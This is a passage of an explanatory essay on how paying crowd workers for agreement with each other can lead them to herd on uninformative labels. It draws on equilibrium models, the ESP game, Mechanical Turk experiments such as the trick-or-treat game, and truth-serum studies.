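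Stability also depends on the shape of the data. In the paper, replacing the item's bell curve with a lopsided one moves the balance point towards the longer tail but leaves it unstable. The exception is when impressions fall into well-separated clusters, where a cutoff between two clusters can be stable. A worker slightly above the cutoff can infer that the item probably belongs to the upper cluster, and that most colleagues will be well above the cutoff. Giving everything the same label remains stable too. Photographs of cats and dogs probably form clusters, because few animals are halfway between the two. Rudeness, essay quality and the helpfulness of a chatbot's reply seem more likely to vary by degrees.

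### The effort of looking

The discussion so far assumes that workers know what they saw and only decide whether to report it. But reading a comment carefully takes time that a worker could spend on other paid tasks. *Learning to Incentivize* works out when careful reading is worthwhile under output agreement. A careful worker is right with probability *P*<sub>H</sub>, and a careless one with the lower probability *P*<sub>L</sub>. If the other workers are right with average probability *m*, being careful raises the chance of a match by (*P*<sub>H</sub> − *P*<sub>L</sub>)(2*m* − 1).

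The second factor makes one worker's effort depend on everyone else's. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the bonus for a match is 10 cents, careful workers are right 80% of the time, and workers who only glance are right 60% of the time. If everyone else is careful, a worker who reads carefully earns an average of 1.2 cents more per comment than one who glances. If everyone else only glances, the difference is 0.4 cents, because matching a colleague who is often wrong is largely luck.

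Careful reading can therefore decline in stages. Suppose the cost of reading carefully varies between workers and comments, spread evenly from nothing to 2 cents. When everyone is careful, reading carefully is worth 1.2 cents, so workers stop doing it in the 40% of cases where it costs more. Their colleagues' labels become less reliable, the value of careful reading falls to 0.88 cents, and only 44% of readings remain worthwhile. The decline stops when one reading in three is careful and average accuracy is 67%. The requester would have to raise the bonus to about 17 cents to keep everyone careful. If the requester could check each label against the truth, 10 cents would be enough.

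If labelling a comment at a glance is no more accurate than tossing a coin, there is also an equilibrium in which no worker makes any effort. Nobody gains by reading carefully, because the colleague's label is random whatever the comment contains. *Learning to Incentivize* notes that workers earn strictly less in this equilibrium than in the one where they read carefully, so this is another case in which a group can be stuck with behaviour that pays badly.

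A requester can try to select workers instead of motivating all of them. In *Dwelling on the Negative*, Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) assume that effort is equally burdensome for all workers but that ability varies. With suitable payments for matching, only workers above a chosen level of quality find it worthwhile to take part and make the effort. This could prevent the unravelling, because careless colleagues reduce the value of care. But capable workers could still all give the same label.

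The calculation in *Learning to Incentivize* is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that careless workers make their mistakes independently. In practice they can fall back on the common label, which is easier to match than a hasty guess. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, acknowledge that their own earlier scheme, which used output agreement, is open to simple collusion on an uninformative report. The rare-label example shows that a worker may not even need anyone to collude with. With everyone else honest, 80% accuracy and a 10-cent bonus, careful reading compares with always saying "harmless" as follows:

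| Share of comments that are abusive | Chance of a match: careful reading | Chance of a match: always "harmless" | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 50% | 1.8 cents |
| 40% | 68% | 56% | 1.2 cents |
| 30% | 68% | 62% | 0.6 cents |
| 20% | 68% | 68% | nothing |
| 10% | 68% | 74% | −0.6 cents |

Workers therefore lose the incentive to make an effort before they lose the incentive to report honestly. If 30% of the comments are abusive, a worker who has read a comment does best to report what they saw. But if reading it costs them more than 0.6 cents in effort, they do better to skip it and answer "harmless".

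Carelessness also speeds up the drift on borderline items. In the bell-curve example, the cutoff moves at a rate proportional to the variance of the workers' personal errors, so halving the typical size of those errors would make it drift a quarter as fast. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* suggests that workers who make little effort are most likely to move the cutoff, although it doesn't model effort directly.

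Real data suggest that the reward for effort is often small. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, applied several payment rules to three million peer assessments by students on the online course platform edX. Under every rule, the gain from effort was relatively low because the assessors frequently disagreed. The payments were simulated, so the study measures the students' incentives but not how they would respond to them.

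### Learning what pays

Few workers are likely to calculate probabilities, but they may reach the same result by noticing which answers earn money. Shnayder and colleagues study this with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology. Each worker follows a simple strategy, such as being honest or always giving one label. A strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average pay minus the average pay of all workers.

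In the pet project, honest workers match each other 68% of the time and match a worker who always says "cat" half the time. If all workers either answer honestly or always say "cat", honesty pays better only when more than 74% are honest. Below that share, the "cat" strategy earns more and spreads until nobody is honest.

The result also depends on what the dishonest workers do. Suppose half the population is honest, a quarter always says "cat" and a quarter always says "dog". Honest workers earn 0.59 per photograph and the others earn 0.50, so honesty spreads. If 40% of the population always says "cat" and 10% always says "dog" instead, the "cat" workers earn 0.65 and eventually take over. Herding is therefore less likely when dishonest workers have no obvious answer in common.

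Shnayder and colleagues found the same pattern in an example with strongly correlated signals, where the population could end up giving everything a single label even when at least half of it began honest. In their example where workers rarely see one of the labels, honesty isn't an equilibrium under output agreement, so learning doesn't lead workers to it.

They then tried more realistic conditions, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to estimate how students' marks relate to one another on 104 questions. For each question they started from 100 random mixes of strategies and counted how many led to honesty. They conclude that output agreement can be very unstable in a population that learns, even when honesty is an equilibrium. Most of the questions allowed three or more marks, so students could herd partially by merging two neighbouring marks, for instance by giving a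 0 to work that deserved either a 0 or a 1. Merging marks loses some information and raises the rate of agreement. Shnayder and colleagues describe it as an intermediate step between honesty and giving everyone the same mark.

The simulation probably makes honesty look more fragile than it is. For a question with three possible marks, it includes eight strategies and treats every starting mix as equally likely, so on average only one worker in eight begins honest. A real project would presumably start with many more honest workers. The data come from students who were not scored on their assessments, so they can be used to measure how much assessors disagree, but not how people respond to being paid for agreement. The model also leaves out chance events and the peculiarities of small groups.

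Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, ask whether competent learning is enough to make workers honest. A common standard for competence is "no regret", which means that in the long run a worker does no worse on average than if they had always used the best single strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that no peer-prediction rule that scores a fixed number of recent reports can guarantee honesty from all learners who meet this standard. Their proof uses two workers who follow a sequence of reports that ignores the items. A simpler example is enough for output agreement, where two workers who always say "cat" match every time, so neither has any regret.

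They do prove that two workers who increasingly favour whichever strategy has earned the most so far eventually settle on honesty, or on swapping the labels, but only under a rule that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Under that rule, honest reports that have paid well make both workers more likely to be honest again. Always giving one label doesn't reinforce itself in the same way, because its total earnings never exceed 1. Output agreement has no such limit. A worker who always says "cat" adds to their total with every match, so the same habit of repeating what has paid can lock in an uninformative answer. A revised version of the paper warns against relying on its simulations, which counted any pair that settled on a shared strategy, including an uninformative one.

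### What keeps workers honest

All these models assume that workers care only about money. Someone who dislikes giving a false answer will give up some money to avoid it, and the amount at stake varies a great deal between the cases. With a 10-cent bonus, the worker whose impression was 0.11 gains only about 0.3 cents by saying "low", so a slight preference for following the instructions would prevent the drift. If the cutoff were at 1 instead of 0.1, a worker whose impression was right at the cutoff would gain about 3 cents, and a slight preference might not be enough.

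In the rare-label example, with 10% abuse and 80% accuracy, a worker who sees abuse gives up about 2.3 cents by reporting it if everyone else is honest, and the full 10 cents if everyone else always says "harmless". Honest habits therefore cost a worker least when most others share them. They also protect some projects better than others. If three quarters of the workers on the pet project are honest whatever it costs them, the rest earn more by being honest too. In the rare-label example, reporting abuse earns less than saying "harmless", however many colleagues are honest.

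The strength of such habits is hard to observe, because honest and self-interested workers often give the same answer. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which workers reported whether they were experts, and in the equilibrium that paid them best, all of them claimed to be. When both workers in a pair were experts, honesty and self-interest predicted the same reports, so the analysis treated those cases as uninformative about which motivated the workers. On the project with 10% abuse, honest and self-interested workers likewise give the same answer to the 74% of comments that look harmless to them, so only their answers to the other 26% can show whether they are honest.

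Withholding feedback should slow the drift. Workers who never find out which of their labels matched can't learn that "cat" pays better, and if the requester doesn't publish results, they can't tell how far a cutoff has moved. But workers can still work out the safer label without feedback. Someone who has read a few hundred comments knows that most look harmless, so "harmless" is the label most likely to match.

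Lowering the bonus has mixed effects. If the bonus is 1 cent instead of 10, a worker who sees abuse gives up less than a quarter of a cent by saying so, which hardly seems enough reason to lie. But careful reading takes as long as before and now earns a tenth as much, so the same worker has less reason to read the comment.

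## What can workers match on without talking to each other?

Herding only works if each worker can predict what the others will answer. Sometimes the data make this easy, for example when 90% of comments are harmless, so "harmless" is the safe label. But people can also coordinate when nothing about the question makes one answer better than another.

### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who want to make the same choice, but can't communicate, look for a "focal point", an option that stands out in a way they expect the others to notice too. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, measured how well this works by putting the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked. In the other, the experimenters paired each person with an unknown partner in the room and told them to try to give the same answer. Geurts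 (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most frequent answers, which are enough to estimate how often two people from the same group would match:

| Question | Top answer, free choice | Top answer, trying to match | Chance of a match, free choice | Chance of a match, trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose, 35% | rose, 67% | 16% | 47% |
| Any year | 1971, 8% | 1990, 61% | 2% | 39% |
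| Any colour | blue, 39% | red, 59% | 27% | 42% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11% | 1, 40% | 3% | 21% |

(The real chances are a little higher, because the lists leave out rare answers.)

On three of the four questions, the most popular answer when people were trying to match differed from the most popular answer when they chose freely. Fewer than 5% of people wrote "1" when choosing a number freely, but 40% did when trying to match. People who chose a year freely may often have picked one that meant something to them, such as a birth year, which a stranger couldn't guess. So workers who want to match may converge on a label that few of them would have chosen for themselves, rather than on the majority's sincere opinion.

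These questions had no right answers, and the experimenters told people to match. The results therefore show that people can match without talking to each other, but workers asked for honest labels may never do so.

It is also not obvious why focal points work. Geurts describes an objection by the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who argued in 1989 that standing out doesn't give anyone a reason to choose an option. Each partner should say "red" only if they expect the other to, so the reasoning never ends. Geurts replies that real people don't reason this far, and that it is rational to take this into account. If some people will say the first thing that comes to mind, anyone who can guess what that is has a reason to say it too. Most labelling projects probably have a few careless workers who might answer this way.

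Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) found that people who could not communicate coordinated more often when they could give any answer than when they had to choose from a restricted set. Each rule people used to find the answer that stood out would have worked better with the restricted set, but they used different rules in the two situations. Letting workers type any answer may therefore not prevent herding.

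### Four kinds of shared cue

Workers can coordinate on many different cues, and these leave different patterns in the labels. Suppose a project asks whether comments are toxic. The table gives the labels that workers might produce by always giving the same answer, by looking for offensive words, by guessing what most people would say, or by asking the same chatbot:

| Comment | Truth | Constant answer | Offensive words | Guess at the majority | Chatbot |
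|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult with a swear word | toxic | harmless | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| Friendly swearing | harmless | harmless | toxic | toxic | harmless |
| Threat in coded language | toxic | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| News report quoting a slur | harmless | harmless | toxic | harmless | toxic |
| Remark about the weather | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless |

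Workers who use the same method would agree on all five comments, whichever method it is. They would also agree on the coded threat, but their label would be wrong.

A **constant answer** takes no attention at all and is the easiest to notice, because the labels never change.

A **surface feature**, such as an offensive word, varies from item to item, so labels based on it look like real work. Gao and colleagues mention an essay's formatting, a restaurant's decor and a film's trailer. People comparing two chatbot replies could use length in the same way. Workers have to agree on both the feature and the label that goes with it. The label is obvious for swear words, but a light background doesn't suggest "cat" rather than "dog", so strangers would probably fail to coordinate on the background of a pet photograph unless they could somehow learn the rule. The easiest features to herd on are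 likely to be ones that people already associate with a label, often because there is some truth in the association.

Workers who **guess what most people would say** have to look at the item. Most of their labels may be correct, because the popular answer is the right one on easy items. Their errors are mostly on items where a careful worker knows something the others are likely to miss, like the translator who knows what *embarazada* means.

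**A common tool** can produce agreement even among workers who never think about each other. Three workers who paste a comment into the same chatbot and copy its reply may all give the same label. This is herding only if they use the chatbot because matching pays, but the requester receives the same labels either way. How much this matters depends on how many workers use chatbots and how closely the chatbots' answers agree.

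### The ESP game

The ESP game let researchers see what many people typed when they scored points for matching. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, presented it as an enjoyable way to label the images on the web, which would help search engines and people with visual impairments. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 people had played by July 2008, producing more than 50 million labels.

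The game paired strangers at random and showed both of them the same image. Each typed words without seeing the other's, and the first word both had typed became a label for the image. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (Liu and Miao, 2016) gives an example in which one player types "purse", "bag" and "brown", and the other types "handbag" and then "purse", so the label is "purse". A pair had two and a half minutes to get through 15 images. Each match earned a fixed number of points, with bonuses for reaching five, ten and fifteen matches.

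Players could have matched without looking at the images by always giving the same answer. Jain and Parkes, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, mention the trick of entering "a" for every image. But strangers would need some way to learn of the trick, and a player who tried it with a partner who wasn't using it would score nothing.

The more common problem was obvious labels. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) studied Google's version of the game in *Rethinking the ESP Game*. They explain that a player who recognises an oak has little reason to type "oak", because the partner is much more likely to type "tree", "leaves" or "green".

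The game's defence was a list of taboo words. Once players had agreed on a word for an image, later pairs could not use it. This produced new labels, but many added little. Of the 496 images in the sample labelled "guy", 81% were also labelled "man". Of the 85 labelled "clouds", 68% were also labelled "sky". Colours made up more than 10% of the taboo words.

To find out how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played with people without seeing the images. It used only the taboo words and statistics about which words tended to follow which. Given "car" and "suv", for example, it tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". Over 205 games, it matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. The match usually came on the partner's second or third suggestion, so the program's success didn't just depend on people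 running out of ideas.

These figures also imply that the program matched on only about one in ten of the 230 images without taboo words, where it could only try words that were common overall. So most of its success came from the taboo words. The taboo list was meant to push players away from obvious answers, but it also gave them a shared clue about what to type next.

The program did have some information about each image, however, because the taboo words were earlier players' descriptions of it. Its success is evidence that new labels mostly repeated what the old ones implied, not that the labels were unrelated to the images. Robertson and colleagues note that none of the labels were wrong. "Tree" is a true and somewhat informative label for a picture of an oak, so the ESP game shows people giving vague answers, which is a milder problem than herding on uninformative ones.

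Players thought of more distinctive words as they went on, but these seldom became labels because a pair moved on as soon as it matched. Robertson and colleagues measured how surprising each suggestion was, given the taboo words. On average, a player's first suggestion was about as surprising as an event with a 1 in 400 chance, while the fifth and later ones were closer to 1 in 3,300.

Jain and Parkes show that the rules rewarded this. In their model, each player first decides how hard to think. A player who makes little effort thinks of only the most common words that fit the image, while one who makes a lot of effort may think of any word that fits. Players then choose what order to type their words in. If every match is worth the same and players want to finish as many images as possible, it is an equilibrium for both to make little effort and type their most common words first. A player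 who starts with common words does best to make little effort even if the partner makes a lot.

If players care about matching on rare words rather than matching quickly, the best order is reversed and high effort can be an equilibrium. Google moved in this direction by awarding 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a word was, but the difference was apparently too small or too poorly targeted. Robertson and colleagues tried two versions of their program, one aiming for matches and the other for points, and both chose the same first word 95% of the time.

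The data can't show how much of this was strategy. People may type "tree" before "oak" because they expect a stranger to do the same, or because "tree" comes to mind first. Researchers would need to compare players with people who described the same images and earned nothing for matching to separate these two explanations.

### What everyone knows that everyone knows

Players answer "tree" rather than "oak" because, as Waggoner and Chen argue, output agreement elicits only common knowledge. They describe what a person knows by the distinctions that person can make. If both players can tell dogs from other animals, but only one can recognise a dachshund, then "dog" is common knowledge and "dachshund" is not.

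They prove that output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer that their common knowledge supports, and anyone who deviates alone earns strictly less. This holds whatever the question is and whatever the players know. They also prove that no payment rule based only on people's reports can guarantee more detailed answers without making assumptions about what people know. If only one worker can recognise dachshunds, nobody else's report depends on the breed, so comparing reports can't give that worker a reason to name it.

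Common knowledge can be much less detailed than what each worker knows. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) gives an abstract example, adapted here to pets. Suppose 40% of photographs show dogs, 35% show cats that are hard to recognise, and 25% show easy ones. Ann recognises every cat, but can't tell which ones other people find hard. Ben recognises only the easy cats. He can't tell hard cats from dogs, and his best guess for both is "dog".

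1. If Ben is honest, he says "cat" only for the easy cats.
2. When Ann sees a cat, there is a 58% chance (35/60) that it is a hard one and that Ben will say "dog". She therefore does better to say "dog" for every cat.
3. Ben works out that Ann now says "dog" every time. He does better to say "dog" as well, even for the easy cats.

Both now call every photograph a dog, although most show cats. For a quarter of the photographs, both are certain they are looking at a cat but say "dog", because neither can rely on the other to say "cat". The equilibrium based on common knowledge wouldn't help the requester either. Nothing about any particular photograph is common knowledge between Ann and Ben, so they would both call every photograph a cat.

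Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people reason through such steps. The problem also depends on the type of question. If workers report a number and lose pay according to the square of the distance between their answers, similar reasoning leads them to the average that common knowledge supports. The reasoning can go wrong when they must pick the most likely category, as in most labelling.

Common knowledge also depends on who is in the group. Waggoner and Chen suggest that experts paired with other experts might give high-quality answers, because more is common knowledge among them. Two birdwatchers could both type "woodcock" instead of "bird" if each knew the other was a birdwatcher. Waggoner and Chen also point out that many requesters only want answers that most people would know, so common knowledge may be enough for them.

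### Guessing other people's moral ratings

Some economists try to find out what a group commonly believes by paying people to match each other's answers. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method in which participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate an action would be. They earn money if their rating matches other people's. *When in Rome* explains that the method assumes a norm everyone recognises will serve as the focal point. If most people know that others would condemn an action, "inappropriate" is the natural rating to match on.

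This is a favourable case for output agreement because the true answer is a shared opinion. A participant who privately approves of the action but rates it as inappropriate hasn't spoiled the data, because the researcher wants to know the norm, not the participant's own view. Krupka and Weber argue that norms change between contexts and can therefore account for changes in how people behave. This lets researchers test the ratings against behaviour, not just against more ratings.

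The assumption fails if participants coordinate on something else, such as whichever rating stands out on the page. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by giving participants other focal points to match on. They found the method robust as long as people had clear expectations about what counts as appropriate.

This is evidence that a rival cue need not displace the intended answer in labelling, even when people are paid only for matching. Workers would probably have no trouble matching on "toxic" for a death threat, whatever else was on the screen. The condition about clear expectations matters more for sarcasm or borderline rudeness, where workers don't know what others will think and could more easily match on a rival cue instead.

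Shortcuts also save more time in a labelling project. Participants in the Krupka-Weber experiments rated a few short scenarios and would have saved little time by ignoring them, but a worker with a thousand comments to read can save hours by looking only for swear words. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether people can find the intended focal point than on whether they will keep working to find it.

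### When the cue is partly right

Many cues are partly informative. Longer essays may be better on average, and comments with swear words are more likely to be toxic. Gao and colleagues note that their results extend to cues that correlate with quality to different degrees. A worker who follows such a cue gives the requester some information, so it is less clear that the requester has lost anything.

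Suppose half the essays in a pile are good and half are poor. Judging by length gives the right answer 75% of the time, and a careful reader is right 80% of the time. The readers' mistakes are independent of each other and of the essay's length. The requester could then obtain labels of the following accuracy:

| What the requester uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length alone, reported by any number of workers | 75% |
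| One careful reading | 80% |
| Two careful readings, with length deciding if they differ | 88% |
| Three careful readings | 90% |

A requester can count an essay's words by computer for free, and the length is useful when added once to independent readings. As a tie-breaker, it improves accuracy almost as much as a third reader would. But when workers answer by length instead of reporting their own readings, the requester loses accuracy wherever length is misleading. Length would mislead on 25 out of 100 essays. A majority of three careful readers would get about 22 of those right, while workers who went by length would get them all wrong.

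Workers can herd more easily on a partly informative cue than on a useless one. Under output agreement, a worker's reading of an essay may conflict with its length. If everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, the worker has a 54% chance of matching by reporting their reading and a 46% chance by going by length. Honesty is slightly better in that case, but if more than about 8% of the other workers go by length, the worker does better to join them. For a cue unrelated to quality, that threshold would be 26%. If length were right more than 80% of the time, it would be more accurate than a careful reading, and the worker would do better to go by length even if everyone else was honest.

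In that last case, as with very rare labels, a sincere worker might give the same answer. A chatbot that is more accurate than the people using it would put them in the same position. Whether the requester should want this depends on how many labels they collect for each item. Suppose a careful reader judges the essays correctly only 60% of the time, while length gives the right answer 75% of the time. A requester who buys one label per essay gets a better one from a worker who goes by length. A majority of nine independent readers would be slightly less accurate than length, at 73%, but a majority of eleven would be slightly more accurate. With eleven or more labels per essay, the requester would get better results from workers who reported their own impressions, even though each label would be less reliable.

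## Do people paid for agreement actually herd?

Workers can earn more by herding and often have a cue to herd on, but that doesn't prove they do it. Experimental results are mixed. In one large online game, many groups settled on a single answer within 20 rounds. In other studies, people whose bonuses depended on each other's answers became somewhat more careful or more honest.

### The trick-or-treat game

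*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction rule. The researchers told Mechanical Turk workers a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. The children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. Both types give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at a type A house and 70% at a type B house. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks every child which sweet they received, and pays them according to what they all claim.

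The sweet a player has is their signal, and the sweet they claim to have is their label. If a player has a gummy bear, there is a 66% chance that any given other player has one too. For M&M's, the chance is 59%. Under the experiment's payment rules, these probabilities made honest reporting an equilibrium.

Groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. In the first version of the game, the payment depended on the claim of one other player, picked at random:

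| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

Honest players earn an average of 91 cents a round, but they each earn $1.50 a round if everyone always claims M&M's. The second version paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents otherwise, which is output agreement with a small payment for not matching.

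The third and fourth versions compared each claim with those of three other players, which made it possible to penalise unanimity. In the third, players who all make the same claim earn 80 cents each, and anyone who switches alone earns 90, so unanimity isn't stable. In the fourth, unanimity is stable but pays only 15 cents, against 50 cents for honesty. In a fifth version, people played alone and received 90 cents a round whatever they claimed.

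A player who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or may claim M&M's every time. To tell these strategies apart, Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unobserved state produces observed behaviour. Here the state is the player's strategy, described by the probability of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the probability of claiming them after receiving a gummy bear, in that order. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1).

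The model assumes that a player follows one of four strategies in each round and occasionally switches. The researchers estimated the four strategies from the data instead of specifying them in advance, and most were close to a recognisable strategy. In the first version, one was (0.99, 0.04), which is almost perfect honesty, and another was (1.00, 0.99). Players kept the same strategy for about ten rounds on average. A simpler method, which looked for games where the claims fitted an equilibrium for at least the last five rounds, gave almost identical results.

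The experiment involved 1,988 players in 861 games. The table shows how the games ended, where a "fixed pattern" means that each player makes the same claim every round whatever sweet they receive:

| Version | Average pay if all are honest | Games ending in a fixed pattern | Games ending with everyone honest | Honest players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matching on M&M's pays best | $0.91 | about 46%, all on M&M's | about 5% | about 15% throughout |
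| 2. Any match pays the same | $0.98 | 36%, all on gummy bears | under 4% | 32% at the start |
| 3. Unanimity is unstable | $0.90 | under 5%, with one player dissenting | none | 20% throughout |
| 4. Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | under 2%, all on M&M's | none | 16% throughout |
| 5. Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | – | – | two thirds throughout |

### How the groups reached a single answer

In the first version, all three players in a group were claiming M&M's at the start in only 8% of games. A third of the players followed this strategy from the first round to the last, and another third switched to it along the way. If these players had been spread over the groups at random, all three would have ended up claiming M&M's in about 30% of games. The actual figure was 46%, which suggests that players were also responding to the others in their group.

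Gao and colleagues designed the second version to make coordination harder by paying the same for matching on M&M's as for matching on gummy bears. This delayed herding, and twice as many players began honestly as in the first version. But over a third of the games still ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, which were only slightly more common than M&M's (55% of sweets). In a survey after the game, players said they had deliberately claimed gummy bears once they realised the others were more likely to receive them.

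The payoffs predict this drift. If every other player is either honest or always claims gummy bears, honesty pays better in the second version only when more than 85% of them are honest. Only about a third of players started out honest.

Making unanimity unstable or unprofitable stopped most of the herding, but it didn't make people honest. In the third version, more than half of the players followed a strategy close to tossing a coin. They may have found the payments too complicated, or they may have noticed that random claims are also an equilibrium under that rule. That equilibrium, which 11% of games seemed to reach, is as uninformative as herding.

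No game in these two versions ended with everyone honest, but one dishonest player is enough to prevent that. If a fifth of players are honest, a random group of four will all be honest about once in 600 games, and each version had only 103. Even the flat-pay players, sorted at random into groups of four, would all have been honest in only about 20% of groups. The share of honest players is a fairer comparison, and it still differs widely, at 16% to 20% with peer-based pay and 67% with flat pay.

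### How much the game resembles paid labelling

The game makes herding easier than most labelling projects do. The instructions told players that they could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check. Gao and colleagues chose this wording because Mechanical Turk workers often associate misreporting with rejection or punishment. Players could also see the payment table, kept the same partners throughout and saw a summary of the others' claims after every round. A typical game lasted five minutes, so a player could try a strategy and see the result within seconds.

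The comparison with flat pay has a separate problem. The flat-pay players had no incentive to match, but they also had no partners, no history of other people's claims and no payment table to interpret, and any of these differences could have made them more honest. A group that earned flat pay while playing together and seeing each other's claims would have helped to separate the effect of the payments from the effect of playing with others. The researchers also ran the five versions one after another, using early results to design later ones, instead of assigning workers to them at random.

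Honesty took no effort in the game, since players only had to report a sweet they had already received. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review by Niklas Lehmann, points out that this heavily favours flat pay, which gives people no reason to work for information they don't yet have. That two thirds of players were honest for 90 cents a round therefore doesn't show that as many workers would read a thousand comments carefully for a flat fee.

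Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than strategic behaviour. That seems doubtful if workers can still match each other by always giving the same answer. Flat pay would work less well on such tasks, but herding would also become more attractive.

The game most resembles a job where a small, stable team labels the same stream of items, can read each one at a glance, and regularly sees how often its members agree. Workers under Mechanical Turk's plurality policy had no fixed partners and no record of others' answers to learn from. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) object in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that a repeated game requiring little effort is far from normal crowd work. They tested matching bonuses on a more typical task.

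### Matching bonuses on ordinary tasks

Workers had to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones visible in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read a false hint that photographs like this one showed 60 devices on average, which gave them a shared cue.

Each payment scheme ran in two batches of 50 tasks. The flat payment was 5 cents. The matching bonus paid 1 cent plus another 4 if the worker's count was within one of another worker's count. Under the third scheme, a version of the peer truth serum, a match near the hinted number earned a bonus of 1 cent and a match on any other number earned 6. The table shows how far the average of the workers' counts was from the truth:

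| Payment | No hint | False hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Matching bonus | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Larger bonus for matching away from the hint | – | 0.8 |

With the matching bonus, workers did not herd on 60. If they had all answered "60", the average would have been off by 26. It was off by 3.3, so at most about 13% of them can have given that answer, assuming the rest were right on average. The hint may have pulled counts upwards without workers thinking about matching, because it also raised the average under flat pay, where the answers showed no peak at 60.

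It is less clear that the matching bonus helped. The drop in error from 5.6 to 3.3 was not statistically significant. Faltings and colleagues also tried a flat payment of 1 cent, which gave an error of 2.8 with the false hint, half that of the 5-cent group and lower than with the matching bonus. It seems unlikely that paying people less made them count better, so the batches of workers probably differed a lot.

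The third scheme did best, even compared with the 1-cent group. But it also implied that the hinted number was worth little, so workers may simply have stopped trusting the hint. Each worker did the count for only one photograph and saw nobody else's answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over twenty photographs with feedback.

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for workers in an online labour market who had to identify what kinds of content a website contained. According to Faltings and colleagues, the schemes based on agreement worked best, and Shaw and colleagues thought this was because workers who considered how others would respond judged the website more objectively. Faltings and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Huang and Fu (2013) had workers count the nouns in a list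 of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one random peer improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching known answers did.

Agreement-based pay succeeded in both studies, but on tasks where herding was hard. Faltings and colleagues note that the possible answers were about equally likely, so workers had no common label to default to. A worker who didn't want to count the nouns had no obvious number to choose that a stranger would also choose. Labelling comments for an abuse filter, where "harmless" is right nine times in ten, would be a harder test because workers could usually agree by always answering "harmless".

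### Telling people that honesty pays

Another group of experiments uses the Bayesian truth serum. Participants give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the scoring rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than participants predicted. Most experimenters don't explain the formula and only tell participants that the scoring rewards truthful answers. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work equally well without a formula, as long as people believed the claim.

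Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and report the results, paying 1 cent for each reported head. Half the reports should have been tails, but only 43% were in the control group. The other group learned that an algorithm would assess their honesty, and that the third with the best scores would earn an extra 50 cents. In that group, 47% of the reports were tails. If everyone really flipped a coin, the control group turned about 14% of their tails into heads, and the other group about 6%.

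In a second experiment with dice, where higher rolls paid more, workers again reported more honestly when they knew about the algorithm. One group could also see each option's score as they answered, but this made no significant difference to the rolls they reported. Most of the improvement therefore came from the announcement rather than from what workers learned about the scoring.

A survey of psychologists about questionable research practices used the same method, with donations to charity in place of bonuses. Gao and colleagues report that psychologists admitted to more of these practices when they believed that truthful answers earned more. Lehmann describes several similar results, including an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people who only imagined donating their earnings said they would give 77%, while those who actually had to pay gave 44%. Telling people in the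 imaginary case that truthful answers paid best brought the figure down to 47%. But a study of questions about health, well-being and language skills found no difference between people who heard such a claim and people on flat pay.

Lehmann concludes that the method improves accuracy slightly but reliably. But these results are weak evidence about herding. Participants didn't know how the scores worked, so they couldn't work out whether a shared answer would pay. In the experiments by Frank and colleagues, workers could not all have done better by agreeing on an answer, because the whole group's scores added up to zero and only the top third earned the bonus. The extra cent for heads, not a reward for matching, tempted workers to lie.

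The method also doesn't work everywhere. When Faltings and colleagues used Shaw and colleagues' wording in their own counting task, the average error rose to 7.2 without a hint and 11.7 with the false hint. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and fewer said they would do it again.

Some researchers now consider the question settled enough to use truth-serum scoring as a tool. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of what people consider fair when algorithms make decisions, cites earlier validations of the method. The 10% of participants with the best truth-serum scores received a $5 "honesty bonus". The study had no comparison group that wasn't offered the bonus.

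### A rule that people could understand

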